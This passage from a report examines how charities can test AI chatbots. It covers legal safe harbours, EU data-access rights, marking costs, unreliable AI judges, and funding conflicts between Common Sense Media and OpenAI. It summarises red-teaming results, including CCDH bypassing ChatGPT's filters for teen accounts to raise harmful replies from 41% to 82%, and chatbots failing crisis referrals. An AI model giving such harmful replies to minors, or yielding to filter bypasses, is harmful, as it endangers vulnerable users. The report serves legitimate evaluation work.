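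The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the defence but objected that developers would not have to use it. Its policy manager Rani Govender told the BBC that "to make a real difference for children, this cannot be optional", and called for AI developers to have a legal duty to test.

The objection is a good one, because the developers most willing to apply for permission probably already take the problem seriously. But a duty would not fit easily with a scheme designed for a small number of organisations. The government would have to authorise many more developers, or let them hire an authorised body to do the testing. The second option would limit how many people handle illegal material, but it could make a charity financially dependent on the companies it tests.

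Child protection groups have since called for "legal requirements for robust product testing" of chatbots and penalties for companies that fail to manage risks, in IWF's joint recommendations, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The groups want ministers to use another power in the 2026 Act to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act. A legal duty to test could cover many more harms than the testing defence does, but it would not by itself give outsiders a right to do the tests.

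### Safe harbour for good-faith testers

For most testing, the risk is a lawsuit or an account ban rather than prison, and the AI company can remove that risk itself. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that testers acting in good faith will not face lawsuits, prosecution or the loss of their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from being sued, and a technical one, which would protect them from having their accounts suspended. A charity needs both, because a promise not to sue does not stop a company from suspending the charity's account.

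Software companies have made such promises to security researchers for years, but the promises do not always cover the faults that charities look for. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law should also explicitly protect tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Under the US Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should not bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, which the policy defines as work on security flaws. Someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing another user's messages has found a security flaw, but a nurse who finds that it gives dangerous advice about insulin probably has not.

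Some companies have begun to offer testers legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs fault-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour written specifically for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to relax terms that conflict with it. The safe harbour is a useful example, but it binds only the companies that adopt it. A charity testing a patient's health app that runs on another company's model may need a promise from both companies.

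A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors, which is why the UK needed legislation. A safe harbour may apply only if the tester reports faults privately and waits before publishing. A charity that finds dangerous advice may want to warn patients that day, so it should check before testing whether it would lose the protection by doing so. It can also settle the question in a signed access agreement if the developer is willing to negotiate.

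### The Center for Countering Digital Hate

The disputes around the Center for Countering Digital Hate show what can happen to a group without such protection. The Center, a non-profit with offices in London and Washington, publishes critical research on social media companies and has also tested ChatGPT. X, formerly Twitter, sued it in federal court in California in July 2023 over reports about hate speech and misinformation on the platform.

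X accused the Center of collecting posts with automated software, which X's terms forbade, and of using another organisation's login to reach data held by the analytics company Brandwatch. X also said the Center had chosen data selectively to make the platform look overrun with harmful content, and that advertisers had left as a result, costing X tens of millions of dollars. The Center replied that X was trying to silence a critic and blaming the Center for X's own decisions.

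Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted compensation for the advertisers' reaction to the reports, but it had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. X appealed.

The ruling gives testers only limited reassurance, because Breyer did not decide that researchers may ignore a ban on automated collection. The claims failed largely because of the losses X sought to recover, and a company that could show direct damage to its computers might do better. The Center was also helped by a Californian law that lets judges throw out weak lawsuits over public speech early and makes the losing side pay legal costs. A small charity elsewhere might have to pay for years of litigation even if it won. X later changed its terms to demand $15,000 for every million posts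 that anyone views beyond a daily limit, which would make its losses easier to claim.

Politicians have also pursued the group. In 2023 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee demanded records of its contacts with the government and technology companies for an inquiry into alleged censorship. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including the Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, a British citizen who lives legally in the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress Americans' opinions. Ahmed sued, arguing that the government was punishing him for his speech, and a federal judge temporarily barred officials from detaining him.

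The Center's critics point out that it has urged companies to remove accounts and advertisers to withdraw, which goes well beyond measuring what a platform shows its users. But disagreement with a group's campaigns is a poor reason to stop its research, and critics can challenge the measurements directly. A charity that tests dietary advice is unlikely to provoke a reaction on this scale, but one that tests chatbots on abortion, gender or elections might. The second kind should get legal advice before it starts, record how it collected every answer, and never use someone else's login.

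### Legal rights to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data that an American company could otherwise withhold. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It offers two kinds of access.

| | Data that only the company holds | Data anyone can see on the service |
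|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers attached to a research organisation | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups |
| How they get it | A national regulator approves them and sends the company a request | They ask the company directly |
| Purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU and companies' efforts to reduce them | Studying systemic risks in the EU |

Both kinds of researcher must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds the work and keep the data secure. Systemic risks include serious harm to public health and to people's physical or mental well-being, so a study of bad medical advice could qualify. A British charity could apply to study patients in Ireland, but not to study only patients in Britain.

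Most disease charities would struggle to obtain the company's own data, because research is not their main purpose. The Act's preamble does allow for civil society groups that do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. A charity that does little research could work with a university, which would apply for the data and hold it.

Article 40 was written for social media and search, and covers chatbots only in part. Google Search is a designated service, so researchers can make a good case for studying its AI summaries, including those about pancreatic cancer. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission treats it as a platform or search engine and designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. Even if a chatbot were designated, access to public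 data would reveal little, because people's conversations are private. The charity would need the harder route to learn how often patients ask about diet.

The Commission enforced this right against X in December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including through terms that banned automated collection. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over similar collection. A group could therefore have a legal right to gather posts for a study of risks in Europe and still face a lawsuit for doing so in the United States.

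Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, demand the documents that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems. These systems include those that sort job applicants or decide who gets benefits. If the documents don't settle whether a system has violated people's rights, the body can ask the regulator to organise a technical test and can be closely involved in it.

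A charity isn't a public authority, so it can't use these powers itself, but it could bring evidence to a body that has them and suggest what to test. A disability charity, for example, might show an equality body that a hiring tool rejects applicants whose illness left gaps in their work history. Article 85 also lets any person or organisation complain to the regulator about a breach of the Act. None of this helps much with the low-fat question, since an ordinary chatbot that answers it is not usually a high-risk system. The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

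### Statutory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the EU in requiring outside checks on the largest AI developers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes it the first American state to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These developers will have to deal with auditors every year, but they have no such duty to a charity that uses an ordinary account.

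A domain group probably could not do such an audit alone. A charity that takes no money from AI companies would easily qualify as independent, but few charities employ anyone who can examine a developer's internal records and judge whether it followed its own safety procedures. The audits would also cover the wrong subject for most of these groups. California's similar law, SB 53, focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If the Illinois audits have the same focus, an auditor could approve a company whose chatbot regularly gives cancer patients bad advice.

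Some professional bodies could still contribute as part of a larger team. A society of microbiologists could judge whether a developer is using sensible questions to test if its AI system helps with biological weapons, while an audit firm checks the records. Charities would gain more from a law requiring audits of consumer products for everyday harms. The auditor would then need to know what patients ask these products and which answers are dangerous, and could hire a charity's nurses to help.

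## Staff, skills and the cost of repeated testing

Even with a company's full permission to test its AI system, a charity still needs people to mark the answers. For a single test, it can borrow a few experts for a week and publish the results. A lasting programme is harder because the charity has to keep the questions up to date and continue paying staff after public interest has faded.

### What ten weeks of testing costs

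The benchmark that Full Fact ran, with 22 questions a day for ten weeks, is a realistic size for an example, and Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of AI models as five. That makes

22 questions × 5 chatbots × 70 days = 7,700 answers

If each answer takes five minutes to mark, marking them all takes about 642 hours, or 17 working weeks for one person. Five minutes is a guess, not Full Fact's figure, and it may be too low because the marker has to read each answer, open its sources and score it on five criteria. At ten minutes per answer, the work takes 34 weeks. Having a second person mark one answer in ten to check agreement adds 64 hours at five minutes each.

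Someone also has to collect the answers. If the company's terms ban scripts, a member of staff must copy 110 answers a day from the consumer apps. At a minute each, that takes nearly two hours a day, weekends included, and 128 hours in all. Computing costs are small by comparison. At a penny an answer, using an API would cost the charity £77 in total.

In two other organisations' tests, experts marked the answers by hand. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* covered money, law, health and travel, and the BBC's first study, described in The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, covered news. Larger tests include the daily news quiz in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* and a company's audit of news answers in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. The largest is Samiksha, a set of benchmarks for India described in Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy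 and AI*.

| Test | Answers or verdicts | How they were marked | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | 240 | By its own experts | 20 |
| BBC | Up to 400 | By 45 journalists | 33 |
| The ten-week example | 7,700 | By one person | 642 |
| Forum AI | 12,542 | By software modelled on experts' judgement | 1,045 |
| Stanford HAI | 12,600 | As multiple-choice questions | 1,050 |
| Samiksha | Over 100,000 | By paid workers | Over 8,300 |

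The three largest tests all avoided relying on a small expert staff. The BBC's journalists had about nine answers each to review, but a helpline can't take 45 nurses off the phones to do the same. A computer can mark multiple-choice questions instantly, but patients don't give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from, and a multiple-choice score wouldn't show whether the chatbot had asked about enzymes.

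The easiest way to reduce the work is to test less often. Testing weekly would produce 1,100 answers, which one person could mark in two and a half weeks, but the charity could no longer tell on which day a fault appeared. Whether that matters depends on what it wants the results for. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French government's AI evaluation institute advises groups with few resources to settle this first, by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, and then to start with something small.

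### What updates and versions add

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests each month how chatbots handle false claims. The rate at which chatbots spread false information doubled in the year to August 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Developers had let chatbots search the web and refuse fewer questions, which also made them more useful for some requests. A group that wrote its rubric when chatbots refused more often might have had no criterion for judging web sources. If it adds one, it has to re-mark some old answers to compare them with new ones.

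Evaluators may also struggle to know which version of a model to test. In the trial it began in February 2026, Full Fact couldn't tell which Gemini model people had in their apps, so it tested three through the API. Google replied that the models were out of date and that most people don't use AI through a developer channel. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the API. Google's first objection applies less well to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to the other two models, because Full Fact said it belonged to Google's most recent generation. Google also said that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then and Gemini could have drawn on them, so the retest couldn't show what answers the website gave earlier.

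A charity could answer such complaints by testing both the API and the app, but that would double the work from 17 weeks to 34. Regional differences add more work. If 8 of the 22 questions have different answers in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, asking those eight for each nation brings the total to 46 questions, and someone has to monitor four sets of rules for changes.

The charity also cannot save time by asking each question only once. Britain's Open Data Institute (ODI) tested AI models on questions about public services, such as what capital gains tax is, and found that the answers varied a great deal.

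### What charities have to work with

UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) covers an annual UK survey that had 807 responses that year. It records that 79% of charities routinely used AI, mostly for jobs such as administration and grant applications, but only 6% had researched how the people they serve use it. The 6% matters more here because a charity that doesn't know what its callers ask chatbots can't choose good questions for a test.

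Lack of money was the most common obstacle to using technology better, cited by 63% of charities. Almost two in five lacked technical expertise or anyone to lead digital work, half lacked time, and almost half had no trustee with digital skills, according to Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress*. Almost four in five large charities had an AI policy or were writing one, compared with just over a third of small ones. Only 17% of charities could get money for digital work from trusts and foundations. The Wheel's *New Publication* (2026) warns that without more support, the largest and most skilled charities will benefit most.

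The survey didn't ask about testing AI. Charities that answer a survey on digital skills are probably more interested in technology than the rest, so the typical charity may be worse placed than these figures suggest. Full Fact is unusual in having technologists on its staff and building its own AI tools (Full Fact, 2026).

### The strain on testers

Some tests take longer than their marking time suggests because the material is distressing. Red teaming can be worse than reading it, since the tester may have to play a suicidal teenager or a violent partner and keep going until the chatbot fails. Red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, *When Testing AI Tests Us*, 2025). Knowing that the other party is software may not prevent this. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people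 showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a simulated learner, even if she communicated only by text.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that researchers have hardly studied the psychological effects of red-teaming. Much of the evidence therefore comes from other jobs. In one survey that Pendse and colleagues cite, 93.1% of 188 content moderators had moderate to severe distress. However, moderators may see thousands of graphic images or videos a day, far more than a charity's tester would. The red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

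Helpline counsellors are used to distressing conversations, but a counsellor who tests chatbots between calls gets no break from them. Someone who has survived abuse may find the role-play even harder. A charity could limit testing to two hours a day, but it would need about four people to finish the work in the ten-week example in 17 weeks. It should also check any contract with a developer, because confidentiality terms can stop testers from talking about what they saw.

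### Who gets left out

A test takes about as much work however many people it could help. For a condition with 500,000 patients, 642 hours is less than five seconds per patient, but for a disease with 500 patients it is more than an hour each. A rare-disease charity may consist of a few parents with jobs, who are unlikely to have 642 hours to spare.

Speakers of some languages also get worse answers. In the Stanford HAI study, chatbots correctly answered 79.3% of questions based on the BBC's Hindi service, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. Chatbots may be even less accurate in languages with few speakers, which may also have fewer organisations able to test them. ODI plans a Welsh version of its benchmark, but Welsh has more public funding than most small languages.

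Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project and local groups found that most AI models gave generic, irrelevant answers to practical questions about voting and civic life, often even when the question supplied the local context. Poorer countries have little official help with such tests. Kenya is the only poorer country among the ten members AISI describes in the international network of government AI institutes.

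### Working with a technical partner

A charity can supply the knowledge and let another organisation do most of the work. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar arrangement between the American broadcaster and NewsGuard. The two organisations developed 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. NewsGuard then supplied fact-checking documents, and NPR checked the chatbots' answers against them. This kept the marking separate from the preparation of the reference material, but any mistake in NewsGuard's documents would have affected NPR's verdicts.

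If a charity wrote the questions and a university did the marking, the charity would save most of its 17 weeks. It would also lose control over the timetable. The marking would probably be somewhat less accurate, because a marker who has never worked on a helpline may not notice that a chatbot failed to ask a question it should have asked. The charity's nurses could mark a sample of the same answers to find out how often this happens.

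Organisations can also divide the marking by country. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* used experts in 15 countries to assess eight chatbots. Experts know their own country's laws and politics, but inconsistent marking could distort comparisons between countries, as it could have in the broadcasters' study.

### Shared testing platforms

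The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Weval, a free platform for people who can't program. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* explains that an expert describes realistic situations and what a good answer should contain, and Weval puts the questions to popular AI models. The research group SimPPL used Weval to test AI models' advice on reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed.

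An advocacy group, Our Secure Future, used Weval, a platform that can run a group's criteria on many models, to test whether AI models apply the principles of Women, Peace and Security, a policy framework on women's part in peacekeeping. The group's staff write in the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Models Know What Women, Peace and Security Is* (2026) that the models knew the framework but didn't raise it unprompted. The platform can't make a group's criteria fair. A group that campaigns for the framework will naturally count the omission as a failure, while someone else might think the models had simply answered the question.

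The group also gives up some accuracy. Weval tests models, and the apps built on them can behave better or worse. Large-scale testing also usually depends on AI scorers. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by Padolsey, the founding engineer at Weval's maker, shows that these scorers' verdicts can change with the order of the options or the wording of the instructions. If the platform changes its scoring model or closes, a charity may be unable to continue its series of results, so it should keep its own copy of every question and answer.

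*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that civil society groups and local people helped decide what Samiksha would test and how to score it. The wider project has collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and pays workers for each small marking task. Few charities could organise this alone. Workers who speak the language can judge whether an answer is clear and suits local life, but a doctor is still needed to judge whether a dose is safe.

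Charities can share work without joining a platform. ODI has released its code and data for others to reuse, and *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) argues that borrowing existing tools leaves more time for specialist knowledge and checking. Results are harder to pool because groups record them differently. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a proposed common format. A charity that adopts a common format takes on some extra paperwork and may have to leave out details that matter only for the disease it works on.

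### Public testing exercises

An organised event can supply a lot of labour at once. Humane Intelligence's first exercise in 2024 enrolled 457 people. If each gave two hours, the total would be 914 hours, more than the whole ten-week example needs. But participants choose what to test, so the charity gets a list of faults instead of a failure rate, and experts then have to check the list. Such an event would be most useful before a benchmark is written, as a source of questions for it.

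For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observed three public events and interviewed 26 people. They found that the public could only test systems that companies had already built. They also thought the events were valuable for teaching people how AI fails, which a charity's members might appreciate. Organisers also have to prepare for participants' distress. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* reports that the organisers of a public exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON expected some outputs to upset participants.

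### Automated scoring with expert checks

An AI scorer saves the most time, but it can miss most of the bad answers. NUS AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* tested 14 AI models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school pupils. The judges accepted more than 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of wrong feedback. These figures are best treated as a bad case, because health advice may be easier or harder to judge and the AI scorer in ImpactBench did much better.

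Suppose 5% of the 7,700 answers, or 385, are harmful. A scorer that catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the safe answers would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 293 | 389 |
| Passed | 289 | 7,022 | 7,311 |

If nurses read only the flagged answers, they would report a failure rate of 1.2%, about a quarter of the true rate of 5%. If they also read 500 randomly chosen answers that the scorer passed, they would probably find about 20 harmful ones. That suggests about 290 harmful answers among all those the scorer passed, and an overall failure rate of 5%, give or take about 1.6 percentage points. The margin would be wider in practice because many of the answers are to the same question, asked repeatedly.

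The nurses would read 889 answers in about 74 hours, or two weeks instead of 17, but the charity would get a less precise rate and miss roughly 270 of the harmful answers. Missing them matters if the charity wants to report every dangerous answer to the developer, but much less if it wants to know whether the product is improving.

More AI scorers are a poor substitute for the nurses, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine models from seven families and found that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges.

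## Funding and other conflicts of interest

Months of testing and marking need funding, and AI developers have both the money and an interest in the results. Common Sense Media, the American non-profit that reviews technology for children, has campaigned alongside OpenAI and taken money from OpenAI's foundation, but it has also told parents to keep teenagers off the company's main product. Its dealings with OpenAI are unusually well documented, which makes them a good case for studying the effects of a conflict of interest.

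### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

In January 2024 Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI to write AI guidelines and educational materials for families and teachers, and to use Common Sense's ratings to pick out family-friendly chatbots in OpenAI's online store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work would let families "use our tools with confidence". The announcement mentioned no payment, but a reviewer that has helped a company win parents' confidence will find it awkward to say later that the product is unsafe.

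By 2025 they were opponents. Common Sense co-sponsored a California bill to protect children from chatbots, OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, and the governor vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Each side then drafted a ballot measure to put to the state's voters. OpenAI's mostly restated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from some AI systems, as CalMatters (2026) reported. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure, which would have required companies to:

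- work out which users were under 18 and give them protective settings;
- give parents controls, and alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm;
- stop aiming adverts at children, and stop selling or sharing their data without a parent's consent;
- prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them;
- submit to independent safety audits, with the state's attorney general able to investigate and fine them.

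OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that Common Sense appealed to the company because voters, lawmakers and parents trusted the group. Common Sense gained a rich ally, but it compromised on companion chatbots, first saying they were unsafe for anyone under 18 and then backing "strict limitations" on children's use of them. Money may not explain the compromise, since Common Sense had just lost a fight over a similar bill and faced an expensive ballot contest.

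In March, a coalition of other campaigners, including the privacy group EPIC (2026), asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it let the companies responsible for harm write their own rules. LAist also reported a complaint that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure once voters had approved it.

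The campaign also hid its funding from some of its supporters. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10 million, and describes organisations that backed the campaign without knowing who was paying for it. The leader of one non-profit said that finding out gave them "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Yet OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form for California's campaign-finance regulator, had listed the campaign committee under a name that included "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who knew to look for the form could have found the sponsor, but a small charity does not usually search campaign-finance records when it receives an email about child safety.

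California's new rules came from the legislature rather than the joint measure. In September 2026 the governor signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law requires age checks, parental controls and crisis support within the app. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, so the joint measure, whatever its faults, didn't prevent a law that imposes liability. OpenAI and four other companies negotiated over the bill, and OpenAI supported the final version.

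### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense opened its Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million. The institute sets standards, tests the AI products that children use most and publishes ratings. It also plans to release tests that developers can run themselves. Common Sense Media (2026) named the Walton Family Foundation and five financiers as philanthropic funders. It listed Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, as "industry-related" funders.

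Common Sense promises that the institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and that it has "complete editorial independence" over what it publishes. It also promises that the institute's board of advisers will not include current employees or affiliates of funders or partner organisations.

The launch announcement didn't give the size of any donation, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute could survive losing one. The rule for advisers also has gaps. As Common Sense describes it, the board could include somebody who left a funder last month, or a current employee of a company that the institute tests but that doesn't fund it.

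Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, told Bruce Reed, Common Sense's head of AI, that government AI safety institutes also work with companies but do not typically rely so heavily on their money. Reed answered that the companies had no say in the tests or in what the institute published. He added that companies had been shouting at Common Sense about its ratings for 20 years, and that the current US government was not inclined to do the job itself.

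Reed also said that the institute would leave advocacy to the rest of Common Sense. That division is hard to maintain within one organisation. The joint ballot measure would have required independent child-safety audits, and four months later Common Sense launched a body that tests AI products for child safety. Nothing suggests that it meant to sell audits, but an organisation that both campaigns for compulsory testing and does testing has a stake in the outcome, regardless of its donors.

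### The October 2026 assessment

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of filters, instructions and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17, rather than a separate app or model.

The institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode and ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts across the two rounds. This is a good design because an unusually strict marker or a hard set of questions would affect both rounds alike, but it can't separate the effect of the new features from that of any other change OpenAI made to the model in the same weeks.

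The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported mixed results. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. It also generally withheld instructions for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, according to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*. But it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. It fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms. It still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, although OpenAI had published rules against this. Some protections had become worse since the launch.

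The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it to teenagers and keep them off it for now. It scored ChatGPT on eight principles, with two "unacceptable", four "high risk" and two "moderate risk". The overall rating matches the worst of these, so better scores elsewhere could not make up for failures on safety.

OpenAI said that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Fried gives its replies on four points.

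| What the institute found | OpenAI's reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Parents got no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts | Much of the testing came before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours | Link the accounts, wait a few days and repeat the conversations |
| Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 | The system needs several signals and can take up to two weeks | Keep using the accounts for more than two weeks |
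| ChatGPT missed over a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made | OpenAI's own data shows that under-18s are seeing hotline details more often | The share of real conversations needing a referral that got one |
| Teenagers can leave Study mode during hours set by their parents | OpenAI intended this flexibility | Nothing, because the two sides disagree about what the control is for |

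The dispute over alerts matters most because parents may rely on them. The institute did receive alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and it inferred that alerts depend on an account's history. OpenAI's explanation also fits, because an account that is several weeks old has had time to finish linking. If OpenAI is right, the institute's conclusion is wrong, but a parent who links an account on the night they become worried would still want to know about the delay.

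OpenAI's answer on referrals is weaker. If 1,000 conversations needed a referral and the number that got one rose from 600 to 740, OpenAI could truthfully report an increase even though ChatGPT still missed more than a quarter. Only OpenAI has the records to work out the real share of needed referrals that ChatGPT makes.

### A second test by a group without company money

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which has since renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published a test of ChatGPT's protections for children in November 2026. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes the method. Researchers set up four accounts in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada, with birth dates that made the users 13. They sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse, and judged 41% of the replies harmful. They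 then retried the prompts that had produced safe replies, using simple ways round the filters, which raised the harmful share to 82%.

The second figure needs care. Of the 120 prompts, about 49 produced a harmful reply at first and 71 did not, and the bypasses worked on roughly 49 of those 71. Because the researchers retried only the safe replies, the total could not fall. Chatbots also vary from one try to the next. If every reply had the same 41% chance of being harmful, simply asking the 71 prompts once more, with no trick at all, would raise the total to

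0.41 + 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 0.65

or 65%. At the other extreme, if each prompt always got the same kind of reply, asking again would add nothing. A control group of plain repeats would have shown how much of the rise came from the bypasses. As it stands, 82% is a red-team result and not the rate at which teenagers get harmful answers.

Even the 41% seems to contradict the institute's finding that ChatGPT generally withheld dangerous instructions. The two groups used different prompts and marked the replies differently. The Center counted a reply as harmful if it contained information that could enable the behaviour, even if it also included a warning and a crisis line. If each group marked a sample of the other's transcripts, they could find out how much of the gap comes from the rubric.

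The two groups agree more closely about parental alerts. The Center linked each account to a parent's. The Irish parent got two alerts, the British parent got one, and the American and Canadian parents got none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, although OpenAI had also promised notifications about eating disorders. Linking had evidently finished on the Irish and British accounts at some point, so OpenAI's objection explains the missing alerts about eating disorders there only if the Center ran the eating-disorder tests before linking finished.

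Judging by Center for Countering Digital Hate's *About*, the Center takes no money from AI companies. The page credits "philanthropic trusts and members of the public" but names none of them. The institute is more open about its funders. The Center also has reasons to find fault. Its stated aim is to raise the economic and reputational costs for platforms that spread harm. In October it told supporters about its chief executive's testimony on AI safety to New York's city council and asked for donations in the same message, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It also says that its earlier research on ChatGPT is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). A mild result would have been less useful for all of these purposes.

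OpenAI has raised a similar point about other critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary asks, in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, whether the backers of some advocacy groups own shares in the company's rivals. The question is fair, but a company can also use such questions to wear its critics down. OpenAI suspected that one group was connected to Elon Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street.

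### What a harsh rating of a funder proves

The institute's rating shows that OpenAI's foundation did not buy a good review. It is weaker evidence that the money has had no effect, because even a compromised evaluator might have given a bad rating to a product with obvious faults. In terms of odds:

odds of independence after the rating = odds before × P(harsh rating if independent) / P(harsh rating if influenced)

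Suppose an independent group had a 90% chance of rating ChatGPT harshly, and a group that wanted to please OpenAI had a 60% chance, because the Center and several lawsuits had already made a mild rating hard to defend. A harsh rating would then multiply the odds that the group is independent by 1.5, so someone who began at 50% should move to 60%. A harsh rating of a funder's product would be much stronger evidence of independence if everybody else had praised the product.

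Common Sense's ratings of ChatGPT became harsher as its ties with OpenAI grew closer. It called ChatGPT a "moderate risk" in 2025, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. By May 2026 it had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", and in October it chose "unacceptable". If the ties had simply bought favourable ratings, we would expect the opposite trend. But the product and the tests also changed over that time, so the trend can't settle whether the ties influenced the ratings.

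Anthropic, a second funder of Common Sense, competes with OpenAI. Common Sense had rated Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk", better than its rivals. The rating may be fair, and Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18. But when competing companies fund an evaluator, a harsh verdict on one may benefit another.

Researchers could test for favouritism directly by giving outside markers a sample of the institute's transcripts, without the chatbots' names, and comparing the two sets of marks. For example, the outsiders might judge 30% of answers harmful for both funders' and other companies' chatbots, while the institute judged 28% of the funders' answers harmful and 35% of the others'. The institute would then be two points more lenient than the outsiders on funders and five points stricter on other companies, a difference of seven points in the funders' favour. Comparing only the funders' marks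 would show just two of those seven points. Re-marking would not reveal a bias in the choice of questions, and with so few companies only a large effect would stand out.

As with patient groups that take drug companies' money, influence would be harder to see in omissions, such as tests the institute never runs or laws its parent organisation decides not to fight for. For Common Sense, the terms of the merged ballot measure are therefore better evidence than the rating. Unlike the rating, they suggest influence, but only weakly, because political compromise explains them just as well.

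### Conflicts that do not involve a funder

A charity may depend on visits to its website, where people find its helpline number and donation button. If an AI summary answers the question first, the charity loses readers even when the answer is right, so it has a reason to mark answers down for not mentioning it. The European broadcasters had a similar interest in being credited, but they published separate figures for sourcing and factual accuracy. A charity can do the same, so that readers who care only about whether the advice is safe can ignore the sourcing figures.

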